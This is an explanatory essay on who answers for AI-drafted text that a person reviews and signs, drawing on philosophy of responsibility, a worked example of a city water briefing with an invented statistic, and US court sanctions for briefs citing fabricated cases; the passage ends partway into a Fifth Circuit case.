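# Responsibility for AI-generated work that a person reviews and vouches for

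## How does reviewing a finished work differ from supervising each word?

Responsibility for AI-generated work concerns who must explain, correct and bear the consequences of something an AI system wrote and a person approved. The question arises because language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, now draft legal briefs, software, scientific papers and official notices that go out under a person's name.

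A person can oversee an AI system's drafting while it happens or after it is over. Stepwise supervision means approving or steering the output as the system produces it, whether by word, line, paragraph or action. Finished-work review means examining a completed output as a whole before accepting, changing or rejecting it. A person with several finished outputs can also oversee by curation, choosing which to keep, combine, edit or discard. Any of these can end in vouching, which means telling others, by a signature, a byline or a statement, that one stands behind the work and will answer for it. The person who vouches is the signer, whoever or whatever composed the text.

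### One briefing, produced four ways

Suppose an official at a city's water department has a language model draft a 2,000-word public briefing about lead in household water pipes, which she will sign.

She could build the text phrase by phrase. The software offers a few continuations, she accepts one or rejects them all and types her own, and a new set appears. She reads every phrase before it enters the briefing and can change the text's direction at any point. However, she never sees the continuations that did not make the list, and she cannot see where the argument is going because the text beyond the next phrase does not exist yet.

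She could instead approve the briefing one paragraph at a time. A paragraph is long enough to hold a claim and its support, and she can stop a bad line of argument before the next paragraph builds on it. She doesn't see the other ways the paragraph could have been written, and she sees the documents it draws on only if the software lists them.

A reviewer who waits for the complete draft can see its order, emphasis, gaps and contradictions all at once. She can still change anything, but the structure is already in place, and she may never think of a different outline.

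Picking from eight complete drafts lets her see whole alternatives, which none of the other methods allows. She intervenes by choosing one or asking for eight more. She cannot learn from the drafts why they differ, and if all eight contain the same false figure, choosing among them won't protect her from it.

In practice, people mix these methods. In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Kerstin Cable describes using ChatGPT to turn handwritten notes into an article at the University of Kent. Cable did not let ChatGPT make copy-edits on its own and approved each suggestion separately, then reread the whole text more than once and gave it to a colleague.

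### Tokens, and the time it takes to approve them

A language model works in tokens rather than words. A token is often a word or part of one, and sometimes a punctuation mark. In the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn," an example from John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "Chuck" is common enough to have its own token, while "Mangione" takes two and "flugelhorn" takes four.

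To generate text, the model takes everything written so far and calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The loop continues until it reaches a token that marks the end. (Developers also reward models for good intermediate steps during training, but that changes the model itself and is a different matter from a user's supervision of its work.)

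Even a person who watched every token arrive would miss much of what the model generates. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, some models use "reasoning tokens" before the visible answer, and these do not appear in its text. One of the company's older interfaces can also generate several candidate answers and return only some of them, so software has already done some of the selecting before the person begins.

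The same page puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word, so the briefing is about 2,700 tokens long. The ratio is rough, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, which would make the briefing 2,500 to 3,300 tokens. Approving 2,700 tokens at one second each takes 45 minutes, while reading the finished draft takes about eight. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At the speeds in that range, reading the briefing takes roughly seven to eleven minutes.

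The table applies the same arithmetic, at 240 words a minute, to the other methods. The figures for phrases are based on three ten-word suggestions at a time. The figures for paragraphs are based on a length of about 100 tokens, a rule of thumb from OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*

| Method | Decisions | Words to read | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each token | 2,700 | 2,000 | 45 minutes at one second each |
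| Choose each phrase from three | 200 | 6,000 | 25 minutes |
| Approve each paragraph | 27 | 2,000 | 8 minutes, plus deciding |
| Read one complete draft | 1 | 2,000 | 8 minutes, plus editing |
| Read eight drafts and pick one | 1 | 16,000 | 67 minutes |

Curation is the slowest method here if the official reads all the drafts she is choosing from, even though it looks like the laziest. Someone who picks among eight drafts in ten minutes has skimmed most of them. All these figures cover reading time and exclude fact-checking.

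Closely supervising text as it is generated may not make it feel like one's own. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) had 18 people write short birthday emails and holiday stories on their phones. In one version, text appeared automatically at one word a second, and users could stop it at any moment to edit. In another, they chose from three suggested phrases, and in a third they typed unaided. Users pressed backspace an average of 188 times per text with the automatic version, against 40 with the phrase lists and 46 with plain typing. Yet they rated their authorship lowest for the automatic version, with a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the phrase lists and 5 for plain typing.

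Steering did not save them time either. They took 212 seconds per text when steering and 146 when typing, not counting the wait for the system, although the steered texts were also longer. The model was GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, and a better one would surely need fewer corrections. I am less sure that it would change how people feel about correcting a text instead of drafting one.

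### What approving the pieces leaves untested

Suppose the draft contains the sentence "By March the city had replaced 4,200 of its 6,000 lead pipes." An official who approves the draft one word at a time will accept "By" and "March". She can reject a garbled digit in the number, but 4,200 looks as plausible as 3,900. Only the complete sentence can be true or false, and by the time she can read it, she has already approved every word.

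Approving whole paragraphs removes that difficulty, but paragraphs that each look right can contradict one another. Paragraph 19 might give 2,400 as the number of lead pipes still in the ground, when the figures in paragraph 3 leave 1,800 (6,000 minus 4,200). Omissions are worse, because the official has no token, phrase or paragraph to reject. For example, boiling water does not remove lead, and without that warning some residents will boil their water and assume it is safe.

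She could guard against this by rereading everything so far each time a new paragraph arrives. By the 27th paragraph, she would have read 378 paragraphs in total, or about 28,000 words, which would take nearly two hours.

A compromise is to stop the work at a few chosen points. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, treat the choice of those points as a mathematical problem. They divide a job into stages and allow a fixed number of reviews. The quantity to minimise is the sum of two parts: the squared distance between each finished stage and what the person wanted, and the cost of every review. They make three main assumptions:

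- The expected error at a stage grows with r, the number of stages since the last review. In their simplest case it equals σ²r, where σ² measures how far the requirements drift from one stage to the next.
- A review cuts the error in the newly covered stages to a fixed fraction, κ, of what it would have been.
- A later review costs more than an earlier one, because there is more to read.

If reviewing took no time, the best schedule would space the reviews almost evenly. When later reviews take longer, the best schedule puts reviews earlier, with each gap at least as long as the one before. Reviewing the briefing from the beginning after paragraphs 9, 18 and 27 means reading 54 paragraphs, which takes about 17 minutes. Reviewing it after paragraphs 3, 9 and 27 means reading 39 paragraphs in about 12 minutes, and catches early mistakes sooner.

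Luo and Ding tested the idea on the "related work" sections of 40 machine-learning papers, each written in ten stages. The sections scored 3.93 out of 10 with no review, 5.06 with reviews at stages 1, 4 and 9, and 5.05 with reviews at stages 7, 8 and 9. The late reviews produced almost the same quality but required more reading, 1,797 tokens compared with 1,122. Timing mattered more on a second task, building ten web pages, where reviews at stages 1, 3 and 6 led to a score of 7.74, compared with 6.58 for late reviews.

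Language models played the writer, the reviewer and the judge in these tests, and the "human" reviewer of the related-work sections had the real published section to compare against. The results are therefore evidence about where a correction helps most when the reviewer already knows the right answer. Finding out whether a tired official would notice the error would take experiments on people.

### What reading the whole leaves out of sight

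The figure of 4,200 pipes in paragraph 3 may have come from the department's register, from an old press release, or from no source at all, since a model can produce a plausible number without one. The sentence reads the same in all three cases. A reviewer who spends eight minutes with the complete draft will find the contradiction in paragraph 19 but not where the figure came from.

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes asking a language model to review papers that it had itself selected. The result seemed competent at first, but on closer reading it was so vague that readers could hardly trace the evidence back to the original texts, and it did a poor job of separating strong studies from weak ones. For another version, people judged which papers belonged in the review. The researchers considered reading the papers essential, because a literature review is also how a scholar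 comes to know a field.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that properly checking a general-purpose model's work takes all the time and expertise the model was supposed to free up, because the model does the analysis itself. With a narrow AI tool, which produces a score or a classification with known accuracy on one task, the officer only has to decide whether the output makes sense in the wider circumstances. The paper calls it incoherent to promise that a general-purpose model will save time and also be properly checked.

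Checking a draft doesn't always take as much work as writing it. The official can look up one pipe count in a register in a minute or two, far less time than she would have needed to draft the briefing. But if the draft also ranks the city's districts by urgency, she can test that ranking only by comparing the districts again herself, which takes as much work as ranking them in the first place.

A record of the process helps with the first kind of claim and sometimes with the second. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) grades a text's generation, review, process control and traceability on separate scales. The official who picks one of eight drafts and reads it in full would score high on review and low on control, since Xexéo has a level for AI-dominant production "with human selection or approval". If she keeps no prompts or logs,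 she scores zero on traceability.

The scales depend on honest and consistent grading, and Xexéo's own article shows how grading can be inconsistent. He defines full human review as a person reviewing the entire segment. An AI system drafted much of his article, yet he gives it that grade on the ground that he reviewed its conceptual structure and main claims, which is a weaker standard than his definition.

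### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

If the official publishes the briefing and the figure of 4,200 turns out to be false, people who ask who is responsible may mean any of several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguish causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being open to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. They divide moral responsibility into being the author of an outcome and being open to moral sanction for it. When an AI system composed a text and a person signed it, the question of who is responsible needs a separate answer for each of the four main kinds of responsibility.

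Porter and colleagues count a person or thing as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. It need not be the main cause. By this test, the model and the official who published its output both caused the text. The company that trained the model might also count as a cause, as might a clerk who once typed a wrong number into a spreadsheet.

*Who is its author?* Authorship means being recognized as the originator of a work's expression or ideas, and law and scholarly publishing define it differently. The decision to publish was clearly the official's, but it is less clear whether she is the author of the prose. Lawyers in particular disagree about how far selecting a draft can make her its author. As Cable points out, knowing that AI was involved in a text does not settle who its author is.

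The person accountable for a work must explain it, correct it and bear the consequences of its faults. The philosopher Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), distinguishes having to answer for something from deserving blame for it. In his example, I drive into your parked car. You should not blame me straight away, because I may have swerved to avoid a child. But I owe you an explanation, and you could fairly criticise me for walking off without giving one. Similarly, the official who signed owes the city's residents an explanation even before anyone knows whether she was careless.

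On Duff's account, having to answer for something creates a presumption of blame, which a good explanation can defeat. If the official checked the figure against the department's register and the register was wrong, she has a good explanation and may deserve no blame. If she never opened the register, the presumption stands. Liability, meaning accountability that a court or regulator can enforce, may be decided on other grounds. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person can be vicariously responsible for a harm without having causally contributed to it.

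Duff observes that philosophers often make blame depend on control and knowledge. The four ways of producing the briefing give the official different amounts of each. If she approved every phrase, she cannot claim that she had no chance to stop the false figure, though she might fairly say that she never saw how it fitted with the rest. If she read the complete draft, she cannot claim that she was unaware of the contradiction in paragraph 19. In either case, she does not know where the 4,200 came from unless she checked.

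## Why should a person answer for words they did not write?

Suppose the official reads the whole draft and signs it without opening the department's register. The register shows 2,900 replaced pipes, but the model made up a figure of 4,200. Researchers call it hallucination when an AI system presents false or invented material as fact. Readers will work out that 1,800 lead pipes are left when there are 3,100, and some people who still have one will stop filtering their water.

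Two main accounts explain why she should answer for that sentence. On the control account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she knew enough about the situation and could have changed the outcome. On the commitment account, she is responsible because she told people that something was true and so took on a duty to defend it. Both accounts hold her responsible here, since she could easily have looked up the number and she also signed, but they give different answers when checking is hard.

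### Responsibility as control

Machines that learn pose a problem for the control account. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) assumes that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. On this view, it is fairly easy to decide who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. For example, a technician on Earth may lose a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and society then bears the loss.

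A learning machine breaks this arrangement because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at considerable expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Engineers cannot directly inspect what a neural network has learned, so they have to infer it from tests. A system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

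The developer of the official's language model could not have predicted the 4,200 either. But unlike a lift, which moves by itself, a draft has no effect until somebody publishes it. In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, Matthias considers a similar arrangement, in which an expert verifies every diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places that have no such expert, and it would be unnecessary if an expert were always available.

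His argument works only if checking the output takes about as much expertise and time as producing it, as with the ranking of districts. The pipe count is much quicker to check. A model that saves her three hours of writing is still worth using if she spends half an hour looking things up. If she had access to the register, there is no responsibility gap for the invented statistic.

Matthias also thinks that statistical knowledge doesn't help in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But such knowledge does seem relevant. The official did not know that this particular figure was false, but if she knew that models sometimes invent figures, she had a reason to check all of them. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light isn't excused because he didn't know whom he would hit.

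### Two conditions for meaningful control

A person can approve every output of a machine and still control very little. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses this problem for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over such weapons so that people remain morally responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but they lack a detailed theory of what the phrase means. An operator who only presses a button when a light comes on, for example, is present but not in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

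*Tracking* means that the system, including its human operators as well as the machine, responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. One example of a failure to track is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

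The same test applies to the briefing. The model invented the number of replaced pipes, so the sentence would have given the same number however many the city had replaced. Whether she approves each word or reads the complete draft, the sentence tracks the facts only once she compares it with the register. It would fail the test even if the register had happened to show 4,200, because it would have been true only by chance.

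The methods differ more in how well the text tracks her reasons. She wants people with lead pipes to protect themselves. Approving each phrase lets her steer the text towards that aim at any point, but she needs the whole draft to judge whether a worried parent would know what to do after reading it.

*Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who both can understand what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them morally responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both conditions, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone means well. The same could happen at the water department. The developer's engineers may know that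 the model invents numbers and leave the checking to customers, while the official accepts responsibility for the briefing but believes that its numbers came from the register.

Closer supervision may not correct that belief. A list of suggested phrases might happen to correct it if the list offered 4,200, 3,900 and 4,500 as alternatives, because she would see that the figure was a guess. A finished draft shows her only one figure, stated without qualification.

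Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. In an example from van den Hoven's earlier work, a pilot must find out before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, he may be responsible when the systems later leave him unable to avoid a collision. But he also has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if they failed in their work, responsibility may trace back to them instead.

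By this reasoning, an official who discovers an hour before a deadline that a draft has no sources cannot defend herself by saying she had only an hour left, because she could have asked about sources when she agreed to use the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers have a matching duty not to make that kind of inquiry impossible or unduly difficult.

### Responsibility as commitment

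Residents who read the briefing don't know how the official produced it or how carefully she reviewed it. They know only that the department told them the city had replaced 4,200 pipes, and the commitment account starts from that statement.

The sociologist Erving Goffman showed that "speaker" covers several roles that usually go together but need not. In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk* (1981), he separates three of them:

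- The animator physically produces the words.
- The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them.
- The principal is the person whose position the words establish, and who is committed to what they say.

In casual talk, the same person chooses the words, says them, and is committed to what they mean. Goffman mentions the simultaneous translation of a speech as a case where different people fill these roles. The interpreter speaks, but the person giving the speech is committed to what it says, and often someone else wrote it. People hold a president to a promise even if a speechwriter drafted it.

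A press officer who reads the water briefing aloud on local radio is its animator. It is not obvious who the author is, because the model chose most of the words, but the city official who signed the briefing may have chosen the sentiments by telling the model what to get across. The official is clearly the principal. Goffman adds that a principal speaks in some social capacity, often on behalf of a "we", and her signature as a city official commits her department too. If she had built the text phrase by phrase, she would have come closer to being its author, but she would have been the principal either way.

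Goffman describes how speakers divide these roles but does not explain what the principal owes anyone. The philosopher Robert Brandom does in *Asserting*, an article first published in 1983 (Brandom, 2019). He argues that a person who asserts something permits others to rely on it and draw conclusions from it. She also takes on a duty to justify it, but only if someone challenges her, because people normally treat an assertion as in order until someone questions it.

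Suppose a local newspaper repeats the figure of 4,200 and a reader asks how the editor knows. The editor can refer the reader to the department. Brandom allows a speaker to defer the duty of justification to another in this way. The newspaper can rely on the official because she has undertaken to back the figure up. If she cannot, the newspaper has to find its own evidence or withdraw the claim. The resident who threw away a water filter because of the briefing relied on her in the same way.

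Brandom's example of a parrot suggests one reason why the official can't refer everyone to the model, as if she were just another newspaper. The parrot has learned to say "It's getting warmer" whenever the temperature passes 80 degrees. It is reliable, but it doesn't assert anything, because it can't tell a reason for its remark from a reason against it, or work out what follows from the remark.

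Unlike the parrot, a language model asked to defend the figure may produce a relevant argument, along with a source, real or invented. The better reason to refuse the deferral comes from Brandom's view that a community grants the standing to assert, as adults gradually grant it to children. No community has a settled practice of accepting "the model said so" as a final answer. The model also cannot issue a correction in the department's name. Brandom's theory does allow that people may one day accept such deferrals, since for him a justification is whatever the community treats as one.

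Brandom thinks that someone who does not understand a sentence cannot properly assert it. Suppose a draft explains that the city adds orthophosphate to the water to limit corrosion, and the official who signs it has no idea what would count as evidence against this. Residents will take the sentence as her assertion, but she cannot do what a person undertakes to do by asserting something. So even on the commitment account, the signer needs some knowledge, though much less than she would gain by checking the whole text.

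It also explains the problem with a line at the bottom that reads "AI helped to draft this briefing, which may contain errors." If the line means that the department will not defend its figures, residents have no permission to rely on them, and publishing them had little point. If the department still expects residents to rely on the figures, the line has not reduced its duty.

On this account, once someone challenges the invented statistic, the official has to justify it, and since she can't, she has to withdraw it and tell the newspaper. This would be true even if she had been careful. Brandom distinguishes the duty to justify an assertion from liability to punishment, much as Duff separates answering for something from deserving blame.

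### Signing without a chance to check

The obvious objection is that holding reviewers responsible makes them scapegoats. Suppose a department gives an official twelve AI-drafted briefings a day, each with 30 claims that need checking. Checking every claim at two minutes each would take twelve hours. She signs all twelve briefings by five o'clock because her job requires it. When someone discovers a false figure, her employer points to her signature. Writers on automation call a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled.

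Defenders of the control account have good reason to object. Matthias thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not have sufficiently controlled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a strict legal duty to take responsibility does not in itself give people control, because they may lack the training and experience to see the machine's actions as their own. Similarly, an office rule that "the signer is responsible" does not give the signer more time to check the work.

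The usual reply is that she controlled whether to sign. If she cannot check the briefing, she can refuse to vouch for it, and if she vouches anyway, she is responsible for doing so. This reply is strong because it answers the objection on its own terms. She may have had no control over the model or the number of pipes, but the false assurance to the residents was her own act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin.

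She also has options besides signing or refusing that would let her vouch only for what she can defend. She could cut the statistic, ask the engineer who keeps the register to confirm it, or sign a statement that she has checked the safety advice but not the ranking of districts.

The reply is weaker when refusing has serious consequences. If the official would lose her job, her signature is only weakly voluntary, and philosophers who tie responsibility to control commonly count coercive threats as excuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case in which a captain orders a man, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have all the prisoners shot if Jim refuses. They cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. By the same reasoning, much of the responsibility for the twelve briefings belongs to whoever set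 the quota.

The official's situation is only partly like Jim's. Jim saves lives by cooperating and knows what will happen if he does, whereas the official protects herself by signing, at a risk to residents who had no say and can't see the pressure she is under. The threat reduces how much blame she deserves, but she still has a duty to correct the figure once she learns that it is false, and the threat gives her manager a duty to help her.

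Sometimes refusing to sign would hurt the readers. Suppose a water main bursts at night and the model drafts a notice telling 900 households not to drink from the tap. The official can't confirm the number until morning. She should sign anyway, because a late warning is worse than a wrong number, and she can leave the number out or mark it as unconfirmed. If she leaves it in and it proves false, she still owes an explanation, but the urgency of the warning is a good one.

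A signer's refusal also does little for the public if a colleague signs in her place an hour later. The right to refuse can make it fair to hold her responsible for what she signs, but its effect on the accuracy of the briefings depends on what the department does after she refuses.

### When no member can check the whole

The obstacles to checking so far have been time and pressure, but in some work one person could not check everything, however willing. The philosopher John Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. His central example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the experiment or verified every part of it, because it required several specialisms and more years of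 work than one person has.

Hardwig thinks this kind of dependence is often rational. He concludes that either a person can know something when other people hold the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. In both cases, most large-scale science would end if people could vouch only for what they had personally checked.

A physicist who depends on 98 colleagues can question the one whose calibration she trusts. In Brandom's terms, that colleague has made an assertion and must defend it. The official depends on the engineer who keeps the register in the same way. But nobody has undertaken to defend a figure that the model produced without a source, so the official's reliance on it is unlike the physicist's reliance on her colleagues.

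Physicists also rely on detectors, although a detector can't take responsibility for its readings. This is reasonable because somebody has tested the detector, knows how often it goes wrong and will answer for the test. The department could treat a language model the same way for a narrow job, such as copying totals from the register into a standard sentence. It would need to measure the error rate and name a person who vouches for the measurement. A good record on that job would give the official very little evidence about whether the model had ranked the districts sensibly.

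### Judgements that nobody owns

In Hardwig's example, no one can check all of the work, but each piece belongs to somebody. When a person and an AI system produce work together, some pieces may belong to no one. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, observes that a person may write every sentence of a text while the system supplies its central angle, or the system may write most of it while following the person's plan. The finished text does not show which happened. Ye is concerned with "unowned judgment", an evaluation, claim or decision shaped by AI that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind.

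Besides the false number, the briefing contains a judgement of this kind. Its sentence about pipes gives the number replaced, although residents might care more about the number left. The official approved a sentence that read well, without ever deciding to put it that way. If a resident asked her why the briefing stressed the good news, the official might realise that she had no answer.

This differs from Matthias's gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Here an official has her name on the page but does not grasp the judgement. Ye argues that asking whether someone used AI will not reveal the problem. One peer reviewer may take a criticism from a model, test it against the paper and agree with it, which makes the criticism the reviewer's own. Another may submit an objection that he could not explain if asked. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden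 prompts to catch reviewers who had broken a ban on language models, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye thinks such detection cannot separate the two reviewers, because it shows only that someone used a model.

Ye proposes that people describe what the AI system did, since correcting grammar is very different from recommending a decision. Ye also proposes that institutions set up "judgment ownership checkpoints", which are particular decisions that a named person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and correct. Finally, Ye wants institutions to protect people who disclose their use of AI, and cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use because colleagues might think they were lazy. This prevented the newsrooms from developing shared rules about which uses were acceptable.

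The checkpoints are the most useful of these for a signer because they do not require a record of every prompt and revision. For the water briefing, the department might choose the pipe count, the ranking of districts and the safety advice as checkpoints. The official could answer for the advice and an engineer for the count. If nobody could answer for the ranking, the department would have a good reason to leave it out.

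Ye offers the proposals in a short position paper and has not tested them. They would fail if a department added three names to a form but gave none of the three people any time, which would create more scapegoats without improving the briefings. Ye concedes that a record of how a judgement arose cannot show whether the reviewer has really taken responsibility for it. The natural way to find out is to ask reviewers to defend a few of their judgements before publication, but that also takes time.

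Someone also has to remain responsible for a text after it is finished. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, worries about finished texts that gain acceptance when nobody remains who can give reasons for them, answer objections or withdraw them. Jing's example is a historical report whose citations are all genuine but whose main conclusion merely repeats another scholar's view and ignores contrary evidence in the original documents. Other writers may then cite the report as an established interpretation. Jing wants published work to come with access to its materials, a way to revise it and someone responsible for it, but accepts that none of this would guarantee its truth.

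An institution can be responsible instead of an individual, which matters because people change jobs. The city may use the 4,200 figure in next year's budget, and a resident may first challenge it the year after, when the official has left. Someone at the department will then need the authority to withdraw the briefing and enough of a record to discover that the number never had a source.

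## What do courts hold a lawyer to who signs an AI-drafted brief?

Unlike the water official, lawyers have rules that spell out what they promise when they sign a document. Since 2023, judges have applied these rules to hundreds of court filings written with the help of a language model. Most of these filings are briefs, in which a lawyer argues a client's side and cites earlier decisions in support. Anyone who looks up a made-up decision in a brief will find that it doesn't exist.

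### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs signatures in US federal trial courts. A lawyer who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal claims have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing the law. A separate clause covers claims of fact. She makes both certifications to the best of her knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

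The lawyer therefore guarantees only that she looked into the brief as a competent lawyer would, not that everything in it is right. Judge Julie Robinson explained in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the District of Kansas, that good faith alone is not enough. She asked whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, regardless of what the lawyer who filed it believed.

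Courts disagree about whether sanctions require bad faith when a judge raises the problem unprompted. The federal appeals court that covers New York requires a finding of bad faith in such cases because the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the paper first. In Kansas, Judge Robinson raised the matter herself but still applied the reasonable-lawyer test. An honest but careless signer could therefore be fined under Rule 11 in Kansas but not in New York.

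Under appeals courts' own rules, a lawyer must sign every brief and support its arguments with citations to authorities, and the court can suspend or disbar her for "conduct unbecoming". In December 2025 an advisory committee of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that anyone who signs a filing there attests that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its accuracy, no matter who prepared it or how.

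Rule 11 resembles the control account of responsibility, since it judges signers by what they could have found out. The Ninth Circuit committee's wording is closer to the commitment account. The two accounts rarely lead to different verdicts when a brief cites an invented case, because any reasonable inquiry would have shown that the case doesn't exist.

### The brief that no licensed lawyer had checked

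The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) began as an asylum appeal. At Sethi Law Group, a Californian immigration firm, a lawyer prepared the statement of facts for each brief, and law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments and found cases to support them. Mike Sethi reviewed the briefs in this appeal and was the only person to sign them. His colleague William Rounds, who argued the appeal, later told the judges that no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited by the graduate working on it.

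Two of those cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", did not exist. The opening brief also attributed quotations to two real decisions that did not contain them, and the reply brief misdescribed others. The firm had banned AI and told its writers to check every citation, which Sethi and Rounds gave as their reason for not suspecting a language model.

Rounds found the two false citations while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called typographical errors by replacing the invented cases with two real ones that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither real case supported the main points for which the brief had cited the invented one. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that somebody might have. In a later written response, both lawyers accepted that AI had probably produced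 the errors. They also said that they did not normally check the citations in their writers' drafts, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession".

The judges held that researching or drafting with AI doesn't break the court's rules, but that Sethi broke them by signing and filing a brief that cited invented cases. The breach was the same whether a model or a graduate had invented them, and whether or not Sethi knew. The firm's ban was no defence, because by signing the brief he vouched for it regardless of how his staff had written it.

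The court imposed these penalties in June 2026:

- Sethi and Rounds each had to pay $2,500, and neither could practise before the Ninth Circuit for six months.
- They had to send the order to every lawyer at their firm, and to the clients, opposing lawyers and presiding judges in all their pending cases.
- For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury, in each filing, whether anyone used AI and which tool. The statement must also certify that the signer personally reviewed the filing and that its citations and quotations refer to existing authority.
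- The clerk sent the order to the State Bar of California, which can impose its own discipline.

The clients had already won. The same judges had granted their petition seven months earlier.

### Reading the cases as well as finding them

The Ninth Circuit judges borrowed a distinction between fabrications and inaccuracies from Varun Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. A fabrication is a case or quotation that does not exist, while an inaccuracy is a claim about a real source that the source doesn't support. For example, Sethi's reply brief cited a real decision, *Singh v. Gonzales*, as recognising that minor translation errors are not a reason to disbelieve an asylum seeker, but *Singh* is about a late motion to reopen a case.

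The judges thought inaccuracies might be more dangerous in the long run, because a lawyer or judge can't detect them by looking up the case's name. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested two research products made for lawyers and found that they hallucinated, in this broader sense, on 17% and 33% of questions. The judges acknowledged that the rates may have fallen since.

The Ninth Circuit expects a lawyer who signs a brief to do more than check that each cited case is real and roughly on topic. The signer must also read the decisions and judge whether they support what the brief claims. Sethi's brief quoted a sentence about torture claims and attributed it to *Kamalthas*. The sentence appears in a different decision, and although *Kamalthas* supports the general idea, the judges still counted the citation as a violation. They also rejected the excuse that the disputed citations concerned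 minor points, but made an exception for ordinary typing errors.

Reading the cited cases takes far more time than confirming that they exist. Suppose a brief cites 30 decisions of 4,000 words each. Looking them up at a minute apiece takes half an hour, while reading them in full at 240 words a minute takes more than eight hours. The judges did not say whether a lawyer must read every page of a long decision, and many lawyers would read only the relevant parts. Still, a lawyer who receives a finished draft has all of this reading left to do, much of which she would have done while drafting if she had found the cases herself.

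Asking the model to fix its own errors doesn't replace the lawyer's review. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

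Lawyers often read a precedent generously, and the Ninth Circuit judges acknowledged that some AI errors are hard to tell apart from poor legal reasoning. They punished what they called gross misrepresentations, such as the use of *Singh*, and left open how wrong a reading must be before it breaks the rules.

### Why the Fifth Circuit rejected an AI certificate

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) dealt with a brief whose errors would not have been caught by checking that the cited cases existed. Jennifer Walker Elrod is chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The appeal challenged a trial judge's order that a lawyer and his firm pay about $33,000 for suing without properly investigating the client's story. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, signed the reply brief arguing against that penalty.

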